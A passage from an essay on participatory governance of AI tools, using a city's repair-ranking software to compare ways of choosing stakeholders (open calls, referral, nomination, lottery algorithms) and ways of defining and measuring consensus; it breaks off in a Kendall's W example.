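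But rights leave most of the list undecided. In Valentini's hiring example, once the candidates are excluded, the choice could still belong to the whole department, a committee, or a committee with outside members. Valentini concludes that there is no general solution and that the answer depends on the purpose of the practice and on local circumstances. That seems right but incomplete. If the repair service exists to fix dangerous homes, people who live with the dangers have a better claim to take part than people with money in the software. An office that said its purpose was to clear the backlog cheaply would end up with a different list, though, so tenants would also need to be able to dispute the purpose.

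### Models with no particular use

These corrections all assume that someone knows roughly what the system is for. Developers of general-purpose models mostly don't, because other organisations adapt the models to thousands of tasks. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in an AI system that faces the public. Under Goodin's "possibly affected" test the answer is close to yes, so the test doesn't help a developer decide whom to invite.

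Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, reviewed attempts to involve outsiders in shaping these models, such as paying people to rate a model's answers, asking the public to help write rules for its behaviour, and recruiting experts to look for flaws. Most did little more than consult participants. Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits what such efforts can achieve, partly because the companies that own the models have little incentive to share control, especially if they are not liable for what others do with them. They also argue that a model meant for every context gives participants nothing specific to judge, whoever owns it. For example, a teacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in their own classroom, but would find it much harder to say whether it is more important for a model to be respectful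 or to convey clear intentions.

Their answer is to move most participation closer to particular uses. They describe three layers:

- The *foundation* is the general model.
- The *subfloor* holds shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as healthcare, ideally under the control of non-profits, unions or local governments.
- The *surface* is a specific tool in a specific place.

If the repair vendor had built its tool on a general language model, tenants' unions from several cities could maintain a shared set of complaints written in poor English and test every housing tool on it. The tenants of this city would then decide whether they wanted the tool and what it should prioritize, without having to repeat the general testing. Both groups would be much easier to identify than "everyone".

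This is the most practical answer available, but Suresh and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical cases, so it still needs a trial. It also leaves out some people, such as writers whose work went into the training data, who are affected however anyone uses the model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that these writers negotiate over licences through a body such as a media workers' union, since one writer has too little leverage.

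Decisions about a foundation model also limit what people can change in the tools built on it. Suresh and colleagues note that an adapted model inherits the biases of the foundation model. If that model misreads tenants' complaints, the tenants can reject the tool, but they can't retrain the model. Some uses also have no process owner. A caseworker who pastes complaints into a public chatbot and asks which is most urgent has changed how the office ranks repairs, though nobody has drawn up a list of stakeholders.

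## Which procedures could take the choice away from the developer?

Once the affected groups are listed, someone other than the process owner can choose which people come to the workshops. In the repair project, tenants could volunteer, name one another, send someone from an organisation, elect representatives or enter a lottery. Each method takes some, but not all, of the choice away from the housing office.

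### Open calls

In an open call, the office publishes an invitation and people who think the tool affects them reply. Members of a group nobody had thought of can still come forward, which is an advantage over any list. But the office writes the invitation and decides where it appears, in which languages, and when the meetings are held. A notice saying that software will decide whose heating gets fixed first would probably attract more tenants than one about a "digital triage pilot". If more people reply than there are places, the office also chooses among them, unless it has committed to another rule beforehand.

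Open calls mostly miss people who never hear about them or have no time to reply. A notice on repair receipts, for example, will not reach tenants who are afraid to report faults. Organised interests are much more likely to hear about a call. A landlord with forty flats could fill a small workshop by asking employees to sign up.

### Chain referral

Chain referral, which sociologists call snowball sampling, starts with a few people and asks each of them who is missing. A caseworker might name a housing charity, the charity might name an interpreter, and the interpreter might know families who have lived with mould for years without complaining. The organiser asks each newly named person the same question and stops when they name nobody new.

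The organiser has the most power at the start, because the first few people they pick determine whose networks the referral chain runs through. Participants then choose most of the others, although the organiser can still quietly ignore a name. Publishing how many names participants suggested and how many the organiser contacted would make that easier to notice.

The method works badly for isolated people, since nobody names them, and it favours people with many friends. Public-health researchers who use a version called respondent-driven sampling give each participant only a few coupons to pass on, so that one sociable person can't recruit half the sample. Coupons also protect privacy, because the people who receive them decide whether to come forward. A tenant who fears their landlord, for example, may not want a neighbour to give their name to the housing office.

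### Nomination by community organisations

Here the organiser chooses organisations, and each organisation chooses its representative. The organiser can still favour organisations it gets on with, or ones that depend on it for funding. An organisation may also send a staff member who has not waited for a repair in years.

There is a case for preferring intermediaries. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied software that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims. They worked with eight people from the city administration, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations, but no claimants. They reasoned that people can recognise that a decision has harmed them without special knowledge, but often need legal or technical expertise to get it put right. The participants identified hazards that the city's public register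 of algorithms did not reveal, such as claimants being unable to contest a wrong decision. This shows that intermediaries can find real problems, but because the study included no claimants for comparison, it can't show which problems the intermediaries missed.

The intermediaries also differed in power. Dutch city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, and the city has to cooperate with their investigations. Civil society organisations have no such authority and often can't nominate anyone unless a government offers them a seat. AI by All's October 2026 open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asks the Canadian government to give civil society and Indigenous Peoples permanent representation on the prime minister's new AI council.

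### Works councils and other elected representatives

When stakeholders elect their representatives, the process owner has no say in which individuals take part. In German private companies with at least five employees, the workforce can elect a works council, normally every four years. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with an impartial chair decides. Public offices have staff councils under separate laws. A repair tool that recorded how quickly each caseworker worked through the list could well fall under such rules.

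This gives works councils a legal right to hold up a decision, which volunteers and nominees usually lack. They also exist before the project starts, so the employer can't choose the electorate to suit it. But only employees vote for them, so a council could negotiate a ranking that caseworkers like and that makes tenants wait longer, much as the UTOPIA project served the printers better than the typists. Tenants could elect their own representatives, but someone would have to organise the election, and a small group of tenants in damp flats could lose every seat to candidates from larger estates.

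### Choosing by lottery

Choosing participants by lottery is known as *sortition*. It is the usual method for *citizens' assemblies*, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, describe a process that has two stages, invitation and selection. It involves four decisions:

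1. The organiser chooses a population and invites thousands of its members at random.
2. The people invited decide whether to join a pool of volunteers, and report their own age, education and other traits.
3. The organiser sets *quotas*, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.
4. A selection algorithm randomly chooses a panel that meets all the quotas.

The quotas exist because volunteers are unrepresentative. Flanigan and colleagues put typical response rates at 2 to 5%, and some groups, such as college graduates, are more likely to accept an invitation.

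Suppose a large city's housing office invites 10,000 tenants to volunteer for a panel of 20. Half of the tenants are digitally confident and half are less so, but 400 of the confident tenants volunteer and 100 of the others do. If the office splits the places evenly to match the population, a confident volunteer has a 2.5% chance of a place (10 in 400) and a less confident volunteer has a 10% chance (10 in 100). If every volunteer had the same 4% chance (20 in 500), the panel would have on average 16 confident members and four less confident ones. Because the two groups volunteer at different rates, the office cannot both match the panel to its tenants and give every volunteer an equal chance.

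The unequal chances look less unfair if we count from the invitation. Ten of the 5,000 confident tenants and ten of the 5,000 less confident ones get a place, so an invited tenant in either group has a 0.2% chance on average. The quota makes up for the difference in response rates, but it can't make the 100 less confident volunteers typical of the 4,900 who didn't reply, who may be even less confident.

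An algorithm can do little when there is only one quota. If the office accepted 8 to 12 members of each group, an algorithm could help slightly by choosing a panel with 12 confident members, which would raise the lowest chance of selection from 2.5% to 3%. Selection is harder with several quotas at once, such as age, district and education. An older algorithm, LEGACY, filled the places one at a time and avoided people who seemed likely to break a quota later, so it hardly ever chose volunteers with several overrepresented traits.

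Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement called LEXIMIN. It raises the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, calculates the probability with which each should be drawn, and adds panels until no addition would make the volunteers' chances fairer. It then draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

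LEXIMIN was fairer than LEGACY on data from all ten real assemblies tested, and substantially fairer on nine. In the largest, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. LEGACY gave the unluckiest volunteer a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. LEXIMIN also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to pick one. Volunteers could check beforehand how many of the panels they were on.

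*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out two weaknesses of LEXIMIN. It uses only a few of the many possible panels, so two volunteers may almost always appear together or never do. Volunteers can also improve their chances of selection by lying. In the housing example, a confident tenant who claims to be less confident raises their chance from 2.5% to about 10%. With several quotas, a group of liars can become almost certain of a place under LEXIMIN as the pool grows.

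De Azevedo and Gölz propose an alternative, MAXENTROPY, that makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing 20 names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passes. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it resists lying as well as any algorithm can. They tested it on 86 real lotteries and were able to draw a panel in 78. The table gives averages for the lotteries in which they could compare all the algorithms.

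| | LEGACY | LEXIMIN | MAXENTROPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance any volunteer had (47 lotteries) | 2.1% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Highest chance any volunteer had (47 lotteries) | 87.6% | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| Variety of trait combinations on the panel (39 lotteries, scaled score) | 0.908 | 0.823 | 0.914 |

The last row matters because quotas apply to one trait at a time. A panel can have enough women and enough people from damp flats without including any women from damp flats. MAXENTROPY's panels had more varied combinations of traits, but its lowest chance of selection for any volunteer was less than half of LEXIMIN's. A convener who cares most about not shutting anyone out should probably still use LEXIMIN.

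For the repair project, the algorithm probably matters less than the quotas, which the organiser sets whichever of these algorithms is used. If the office set quotas for age, gender and district but not for housing conditions, the panel could closely match the city's tenants on those three traits and still include nobody with mould in their home.

### When a small group gets no seat

Suppose 2% of tenants use wheelchairs and can't leave home when the lift breaks. The ranking matters more to them than to almost anyone, yet a simple lottery for 20 places would leave all of them out about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The panel would need about 150 members to have a 95% chance of including even one. The lottery would still be working as intended, because it is supposed to reproduce the population and they are a small minority of it.

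Supporters of sortition can answer that wheelchair users could give evidence, and that a panel of people with no stake in the lift might well listen and put it first. That may be true when a problem is easy to explain, but it makes the people with most to lose depend on the goodwill of people who have no stake. Another objection draws on *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (2025), which argues that when goods are shared out, people with stronger claims may reject a procedure that gives them only the same chance as people with weaker claims, because it fails to show equal respect for their claims. A seat on a panel is partly a chore, so the comparison is imperfect, but it seems to hold for a seat that could get someone's lift repaired.

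To remedy this, the office could reserve three of the 20 places for wheelchair users and draw lots among those who volunteer. The other 17 members could still outvote them, and people may treat the three as spokespeople for every disabled tenant. Someone also has to decide which groups are affected badly enough to get reserved places, and many would have a case.

Another option is to hold a separate panel. *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), from the EU's research news service CORDIS, describes EU-CIEMBLY, a European project trying this with people deeply affected by housing insecurity. The project argues that assemblies with a demographic mix often still fail people who belong to several marginalised groups at once, partly because the usual ways of speaking in meetings silence them. In the project's local pilot in Colchester, UK, affected communities helped set the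 agenda from the outset. CORDIS does not report whether either design changed what the assemblies recommended.

Reserved places seem better when the group is easy to identify and the decision is a single ranking that everyone has to live with, because the group's members then help make the trade-offs. A separate panel makes more sense when people, such as tenants who share a building with their landlord, would not speak freely in front of the others. But the main panel would have to respond to the separate panel's recommendations, or the office could ignore them.

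### Language models that list or replace people

A language model can draft a long list of stakeholders in seconds, with no budget pressure to keep it short. But people can still cut the list, as *ECHO* did for its hiring tool. *ECHO* also had GPT-4 list the stakeholders in medical diagnosis, and kept only patients, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution, with no separate place for doctors, nurses or patients' families. A convener could use a model more safely by publishing the full draft with a reason for each deletion.

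The ECHO study is weaker evidence on whether a model can *stand in* for the people on the list. The researchers asked 251 students, most of them studying science or technology, and GPT-4 which harms each stakeholder might suffer. They pooled the answers, so the study doesn't show where the model and the students differed. The students were also standing in for other people, since few were likely to be developers of diagnostic software or hospital managers. The researchers say that language models alone cannot capture stakeholders' lived experience.

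Some evidence suggests that models' values differ from those of most people. Landemore's August 2026 magazine essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. The models also tended to understate the differences between people's moral views. A panel of simulated tenants might therefore agree with one another more than real tenants would, and the office could mistake this for consensus. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize simulations that replace real participation.

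Better models might reduce these errors, but two problems would remain. A model can only work from what somebody has recorded, and the tenants who are hardest to reach have often left no record. The office's complaints database, for example, contains nothing from a tenant who has never complained. Simulation also gives the developer more control over who takes part, because whoever writes the prompt decides which tenants to simulate and what they are like. Simulated tenants are useful for testing a questionnaire before real tenants see it, but they should not count as participants.

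### The 2026 calls for citizens' assemblies on AI

In 2026, several groups called for public deliberation on AI in general, not just on individual projects. Their proposals differ considerably on who would convene it.

Landemore, a political theorist who has helped to design citizens' assemblies, proposes three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult people around the world, because no government can reach as many people as quickly. People would then deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, and Landemore calls the United Nations its "natural convener". Landemore accepts that the first stage would be unrepresentative, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. But the companies would strongly influence the starting draft,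 because they would word the questions and their models would summarise the answers. People who don't use chatbots would also have no say until later.

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) called for an assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and governments each fear slowing down alone, so they need a witness they all trust. Evaluators who are engaged by a company and apply its own risk thresholds can't reassure its rivals. This is a good argument for an outside convener, but one that independent is hard to find, since even the UN is made up of national governments.

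The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, is campaigning to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is its interim secretariat. In September 2026 the campaign was designing a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed the option of combining self-organised assemblies with a core assembly chosen by lottery. Communities would then decide who attends their local assemblies, and whoever ran the lottery would control selection for the core assembly.

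Governments can also convene assemblies themselves. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes an assembly of about 65 residents on responsible digital technology, which the Brussels region and its environment agency organised in autumn 2026. A group of experts monitors the quality of the content and the process, and the residents' recommendations go to the regional government.

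These procedures could settle broad questions that come up in many projects, such as whether software should rank people's claims to public services, but they wouldn't decide how one city ranks its repairs. *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, says assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, and less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical fault. The same division would make sense for a small panel. Twenty tenants can decide whether damp matters more than a broken lift, but they shouldn't have to work out why the model misreads complaints.

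### A combined procedure

These methods fail in different ways, so a convener can use some of them to make up for the gaps in others. The repair project might do it like this:

1. Before the vendor starts work, a convener outside the project team, such as the city's ombudsman, publishes a draft list of affected groups. Tenants' organisations and a language model both suggest entries, and the convener gives a reason for rejecting any of them.
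2. The convener puts out an open call, asks everyone who replies who is missing, and follows up the answers.
3. A lottery with quotas fills 14 of the 20 places from among all the tenants.
4. The convener reserves the other six places for small groups that the tool could affect badly, and draws lots within each group if too many people volunteer.
5. Caseworkers negotiate through their staff council, and landlords submit evidence in writing, so that neither has to compete with tenants for places.

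Nobody seems to have tested this exact combination, and it would cost more than inviting fifteen tenants to a workshop. For a minor change to the tool, the open call and a few referrals would probably be enough.

This procedure would stop the housing office from picking individual tenants, but it gives the convener a lot of discretion. The convener decides whether "tenants" includes lodgers, which traits get a quota, and whether to reserve six places or two. Childcare, payment, meeting times and the wording of the invitation will also affect who accepts a place. Publishing reasons makes these decisions easier to challenge, but somebody has to make the first of them before there are any participants to ask, because of the boundary problem. If the office hires a consultant as convener, it chooses who makes these decisions. It would have much less control over an ombudsman whom the city council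 had already appointed.

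## What counts as consensus, and who declares it?

Suppose the ombudsman has filled the 20 places on the tenants' panel, and the panel and the caseworkers agree on almost all of the ranking. The remaining dispute is over a feature that moves a fault up the list if earlier repair orders for the same building went unanswered. The landlords' association has objected to it in three written submissions, because the office files old orders by address, so anyone who buys a neglected block inherits its record. Everyone else wants to keep the feature. Whether the group has reached consensus depends on what consensus means and who declares it.

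| Meaning | Test | Who declares it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone agrees | Anyone can see it | Objectors don't need one, because they can block |
| Supermajority | A set share, such as two-thirds, votes in favour | Whoever counts the votes | Depends on the organisation |
| Consent | Nobody has a reasoned objection left | The chair | Objectors can say the chair got it wrong |
| ISO/IEC consensus | No important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue | The committee's leadership | National standards bodies, within eight weeks |
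| Rough consensus | The group has answered every objection, even if some objectors are still unhappy | The chair | Any objector |
| Meta-consensus | People accept each other's values or beliefs as legitimate, or agree what the options are | Nobody in particular | No set procedure |

### From unanimity to rough consensus

Unanimity protects small groups best, but Resnick (2014) points out in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that it lets one stubborn person stop everything by continuing to say "No!" (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.) Unanimity also favours whoever likes things as they are. If the office now handles repairs in the order they are reported, the association could preserve that system by never agreeing to a new one.

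A supermajority vote removes this power, but the result depends on who gets a vote. ISO/IEC (2026) approves the final draft of a standard if at least two-thirds of the votes are in favour and no more than a quarter are against. Under this rule, the feature would pass easily if each of the 20 tenants had a vote and the association had one. If tenants, caseworkers and landlords had one vote per group, two-thirds of the votes would be in favour, but the feature would fail because a third would be against.

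Consent requires less than unanimity. Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of whether everyone is OK with it, since the second question mostly brings out preferences. Someone who would have liked another design but accepts this one is part of the consensus. Resnick calls it capitulation when someone still sees a serious problem but gives up arguing, and that person is not part of the consensus. Resnick also rules out horse-trading, in which each side drops its objection to the other's proposal, leaving both problems unsolved. For example, the association and the tenants would appear to agree if the association stopped opposing the feature in return for tenants no longer asking for evening inspections.

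The IETF falls back on *rough consensus* when an objector remains unsatisfied. The group must consider the objection properly and answer it, but it doesn't have to change the design. The chair then judges whether the answer is good enough and must explain that judgment to the objector, who can appeal.

Rough consensus doesn't depend on how many people take each side. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another, an objector who has already had a good answer recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat the objection. If they have nothing to add, the chair can still declare rough consensus. IETF chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, partly because a hum is harder to mistake for a vote than a show of hands. Resnick wanted chairs to use humming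 to find out where to start the discussion, and complained that many were using it to end discussion. The document's principles don't bind the IETF, so actual practice may be looser.

The 2004 ISO/IEC definition is the most formal. It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't have to end in unanimity.

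### One objection, several verdicts

Applying the ISO/IEC definition to the repair tool means deciding whether the inherited records are a substantial issue and whether landlords are an important part of the interests concerned. ISO/IEC leaves the assessment of consensus entirely to the committee's leadership, which also determines case by case whose interests are concerned. If the chair saw the tool as a service for tenants, they could decide that the landlords were not important enough, note their objection and carry on. But a chair who saw it as a way of enforcing repair orders would probably count the landlords as important and would then have to try in good faith to resolve the dispute, though the landlords would still have no veto.

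Under ISO/IEC rules, opposition counts as sustained only if people have expressed it at minuted meetings. The landlords in this project send their evidence in writing, so a committee following these rules would have to respond to their comments but would not count them as sustained opposition. The convener would have weakened the landlords' position just by deciding who comes to meetings.

Under rough consensus, the chair would ask whether anyone has answered the association's point about new owners. If nobody has, there is no consensus, even if all 20 tenants approve the feature. If the tenants then reply that a building with a long history of neglect is dangerous whoever owns it, and the caseworkers agree, the chair could declare rough consensus even with the association still opposed. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a chair who considered landlords an important interest could find sustained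 opposition in the same exchange.

Who chairs the process therefore matters at least as much as how consensus is defined. The office wants to launch the tool, and refiling its old orders by owner would cost money, so it has a reason to find the objection minor. The ombudsman would be a better judge, and should have to publish the objection, the answer to it and the reasons for the ruling.

ISO/IEC gives the right of appeal to national standards bodies, so an individual expert would have to persuade one of them to act. They can appeal about a draft only if the appeal raises a question of principle or the draft could damage ISO's or IEC's reputation. Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote. The repair project could similarly let the vendor keep building during an appeal, but keep the disputed feature switched off so that the appeal can still change something. It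 should probably let more people appeal, because a tenant has no national body to turn to.

Rough consensus also works better for objections that can be checked than for objections about fairness. An IETF chair can check an objection against the technical requirements for a protocol. The repair project can check how many buildings have changed hands, but not whether it is fair for a new owner to start with a bad record.

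### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

For disputes like that, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, propose a more modest aim, which they call *meta-consensus*. People can go on disagreeing about what to do as long as they agree on one or more of three things:

- *Normative* meta-consensus means accepting that the other side's values are legitimate, without agreeing which should come first.
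- *Epistemic* meta-consensus means accepting that the other side's factual beliefs are credible and relevant.
- *Preference* meta-consensus means agreeing on which options are acceptable, or on what the choice is really between.

Their hardest case is a dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado. A mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, and the Christians insisted that it was a moral one. Neither side converted the other, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods had to suit communities with a range of moral views. They then accepted a package that included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each side still disliked part of it.

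A second case is a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. The twelve jurors considered five options, from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. The jurors still disagreed, but they had come to see the real choice as closing the road or keeping it open in some form.

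Reducing the options in this way makes a vote harder to manipulate. With three or more options, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. This can't happen if there are only two options, or if everyone sees the options along the same line and likes each one less the further it is from their favourite. In the repair project, people could agree that the question is how much weight a building's record should get: none, a little or a lot. They would still have to vote, but the office could no longer choose the winner by setting the order of the votes.

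Dryzek and Niemeyer don't say who should declare that a meta-consensus exists, and they warn that leaders can manufacture one. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, people mostly saw the choice as between elitist and non-elitist options. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect this was because opponents of the proposed model had labelled it a "politician's republic". After deliberation, participants mainly saw a choice between a republic and a monarchy. A housing office could similarly open every workshop with talk of efficiency until tenants stopped asking whether the ranking was fair.

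### The case against consensus

Other critics think consensus is the wrong aim. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe argues that every consensus is a temporary result of somebody's power and excludes someone. In her view, known as *agonism*, democracy should turn enemies into *adversaries*, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries can compromise, but Mouffe regards a compromise as a pause in the conflict. She also argues that ending a discussion always rules something out, and that whoever ends it should take responsibility for doing so instead of appealing to general rules. For example, if the housing office announces that "the workshop agreed", it makes its own decision look like everyone's.

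The political theorist Iris Marion Young, whom Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss, made the related objection that asking people to put the common good first tends to favour the powerful, because their interests are easily mistaken for everyone's. It also discourages people from telling personal stories, which may be a tenant's best evidence.

Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren (2012), in *Agonistic participatory design*, tried to put Mouffe's ideas into practice. The Swedish city of Malmö was planning an incubator, a centre to help new social projects get started, and asked their lab to run three workshops on its design. They built the workshops around six likely users, including a hip-hop organisation founded by immigrants, an association of immigrant women and a magazine sold by homeless people. Most of the officials, investors and business advisers accepted a supporting role, but a few of the most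 powerful left and pursued their plans elsewhere.

The city had wanted one central incubator, but many participants wanted smaller ones spread across the poorer districts, near the people who would use them. City officials doubted that the council would accept this, and turned the dispute into a plan for both a conventional incubator and "pre-incubators" in the districts. The council funded both. Björgvinsson and colleagues acknowledge that the people who had walked out still got the incubator they wanted. They worry that the project may end up as business as usual, and ask whether they should have done more to include their opponents.

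Malmö shows a weakness in any rule based only on the people in the room. Powerful people can leave because they can get what they want in other ways, while tenants may leave because they have decided that coming is pointless. In both cases, the people who remain agree more easily. Resnick's version of rough consensus partly addresses this, because an objection stays open until the group answers it, even if the person who raised it has gone. But it doesn't address objections that people were too intimidated to raise, or deals made somewhere else.

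### Two replies

Deliberative democrats, who think decisions should come from reasoned discussion, reply that Mouffe's agonism relies on the agreement she rejects. Knops (2012) points out that "rational consensus is impossible" is itself a universal claim, and that Mouffe defends it with rational arguments. Mouffe also expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality while disagreeing about what these mean. Dryzek and Niemeyer regard this as a meta-consensus, because accepting someone as an adversary means accepting that their position is legitimate.

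This is a good reply to the claim that consensus is impossible in principle. It doesn't do much about the practical worry that a process with a sound theory of agreement can still be run by an office that decides who speaks and when the discussion ends.

The second reply is that someone still has to build the tool. Malmö could fund two kinds of incubator, but a caseworker has to choose which call to make first each morning. Dryzek and Niemeyer complain that agonists often say little about how to reach a collective decision, which is a serious gap for a design team. Mouffe does accept, however, that discussions have to end. The two sides could probably agree on a more honest announcement: the office has decided to keep the feature, the tenants' panel supports it, the landlords' association opposes it, and here are the reasons.

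Stakeholders can agree on every detail of an AI system without ever having agreed that it is needed, so talk of consensus can hide the earlier decision of whether to build anything. Bondre argues that even in well-designed participatory processes, participants struggle to conclude "don't build this", because the funding and the schedule depend on delivering a system. Bondre cites a Danish project on matching people to jobs, where data scientists set out to build a profiling algorithm but caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked.

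### Going ahead without full agreement

The easiest alternative to consensus is to record dissent. ISO/IEC's rules require committee leaders to record opposition when they decide to proceed despite it. But ISO/IEC bars participants from commenting publicly on what others said in meetings, and allows only the leadership to speak publicly about the consensus reached. The repair project should instead publish each objection in the objector's own words, next to the office's answer. If new owners later complain that the tool treats them unfairly, the office can't say that nobody warned it. But publication gives objectors no power over the decision, so an office that publishes every objection and ignores them all is still only consulting people.

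A stronger option is a veto for the people a decision could hurt most. The wheelchair users on the panel could then block a ranking that left them stuck at home, even if the other members outvoted them. Bondre goes further, arguing that participation risks legitimising the existing distribution of power unless communities can fundamentally change or stop a technology.

But vetoes bring back the problem with unanimity. Several groups will say they are the worst affected, and the landlords' association could cite its members' repair bills as evidence. Blocking a change also hurts people who are suffering under the current system. If wheelchair users block the new ranking for six months, tenants in damp flats spend another winter waiting.

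A narrow veto would reduce these drawbacks. A group could use it only against a feature that threatened its own members' safety or basic needs, and would have to give reasons. The feature would stay off while the vendor revised it. If the group rejected the revision too, someone independent would decide within a fixed time. German works councils have a similar arrangement for disputes with employers. The landlords could not veto the use of old repair orders, because a bad record costs them money but doesn't put them in danger.

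The third option is to give different groups different settings instead of choosing a single answer. Bondre favours systems that can work differently in different contexts, and the Colorado agreement did something similar for HIV prevention. This works well when one group's choice doesn't disadvantage the others. For example, some tenants could report faults by phone and others through an app.

Separate settings work less well for the ranking itself, because moving one tenant up moves another down. The office could split the queue and let each district rank its own repairs, so that one put damp first and another lifts. But then everyone would have to agree on how many caseworkers each district gets. Separate settings can also let the stronger side keep what it already has, as the Malmö compromise may have done. Before accepting a split, the tenants should ask who gets the caseworkers and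 the money.

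## How can agreement be measured?

Outsiders find it hard to check a chair's judgment that a group has reached consensus, so many groups count votes or ratings instead. The result depends on how they count. Suppose the ombudsman takes the dispute over old repair orders to a larger online vote of 80 tenants and 20 landlords. Proposal A keeps a building's full record when its owner changes. Proposal B gives each new owner a clean record. People vote on each proposal separately, so they can support both, one or neither.

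| | Tenants in favour | Landlords in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Proposal B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Proposal A has more supporters, but most landlords reject it. Proposal B has fewer supporters, in equal proportion among tenants and landlords.

### Percentages and thresholds

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the number of people who agree divided by the number who answer. Much of the research on it comes from Delphi studies, in which researchers survey a panel of experts anonymously, show them a summary of the answers and then ask again. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 of these studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage.

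There is no standard threshold for consensus. In a random sample of 100 Delphi studies, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) found that 98 aimed to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that thresholds in one review ranged from 20% to 100%, though most were 60% or higher. Thresholds of 70%, 75% and 80% are common in health research. Proposals A and B both pass at 70%, only A passes at 75%, and neither passes at 85%.

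If people answer on a scale, someone also has to decide which ratings count as agreement. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that compared scales of three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the number of points that counted as agreement also varied between the scales.

Pooling everyone's answers favours the largest group. In the repair vote, 75 tenants could meet a 75% threshold without any landlord's support. One remedy is to require support and also limit opposition. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home*, a plan for a Delphi study, requires at least 70% of experts to rate an item as critical and no more than 15% to rate it as unimportant. If everyone who doesn't support a proposal opposes it, both repair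 proposals would fail a rule like this, with 20% against A and 30% against B. But the rule would not protect a smaller group, such as ten wheelchair users who all objected to a proposal that the other 90 people supported.

### Spread and rank order

The *interquartile range* measures how close together people's ratings are. It is the difference between the ratings a quarter and three-quarters of the way up a list ordered from lowest to highest. On a five-point scale, researchers often treat a range of 1 or less as consensus.

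Suppose everyone who supports a repair proposal rates it 4 and everyone else rates it 1. For Proposal A, the ratings at both points are 4, so the range is 0. For Proposal B, they are 1 and 4, so the range is 3. By this measure there is perfect agreement on A, even though 16 of the 20 landlords gave it the lowest rating. Opponents have no effect on the range if they make up less than a quarter of the total.

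The range would also be 0 if everyone rated a proposal 1, so researchers usually combine it with a measure of support. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a plan for a Delphi study of Norwegian nursing staff, requires at least 80% of participants to rate an item 4 or 5, with a median of at least 4, criteria that Proposal A would meet. The plan describes 80% as the most stringent of the usual thresholds.

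*Kendall's W* measures how far people put a list of items in the same order. If *m* people rank *n* items, add up the ranks that each item receives. Let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then, if nobody gives tied ranks,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all the totals are equal. Here five tenants rank four faults, with 1 as the most urgent:

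| Fault | Tenant 1 | Tenant 2 | Tenant 3 | Tenant 4 | Tenant 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
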